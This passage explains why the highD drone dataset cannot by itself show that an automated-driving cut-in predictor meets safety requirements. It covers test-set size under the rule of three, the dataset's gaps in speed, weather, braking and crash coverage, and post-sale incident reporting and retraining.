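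Suppose engineers want a car to avoid hitting vehicles that cut in. They might require its predictor to recognise a cut-in at least one second before the vehicle crosses the lane marking, and to fail in fewer than one cut-in in a thousand. By the rule of three, they then need at least 3,000 independent cut-ins without a failure, spread over the speeds and weather in which the car will drive. highD has 5,600 complete lane changes. A 20% test set would contain about 1,120, and many of those are not cut-ins because no vehicle is close behind. Even a perfect result on this test set would therefore not show that the predictor meets the requirement. RMSE does not measure how often the predictor recognises cut-ins in time.

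The next table applies the same approach to a predictor for a motorway system that works at up to 130 km/h. The requirements are illustrative.

| Requirement for the data | What highD offers |
|---|---|
| All speeds from standstill to 130 km/h | Mostly 80 to 130 km/h, with few queues |
| Every kind of weather and light in which the system may operate | Sunny, windless days only |
| Braking of at least 6 m/s² at all speeds | No more than 3.3 m/s² in the slow scenarios |
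| Test roads that were not used for training | Possible, if researchers split the data by site |
| Labelled crashes and near-crashes | None |

Krajewski and colleagues list coverage of every time of day and all environmental conditions among the requirements for safety data, and acknowledge that a drone cannot provide it. Other recordings would have to fill these gaps, and crash data would have to come from sources such as SHRP2 or accident databases.

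A safety argument also has to stay valid after the car goes on sale. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a cycle in which cars on the road report situations the software got wrong, and engineers label these, add them to the dataset and retrain the model. A British proposal of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would similarly require manufacturers to report critical incidents involving lane-keeping systems to the authority that approved them. It would also clarify that an active system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions".
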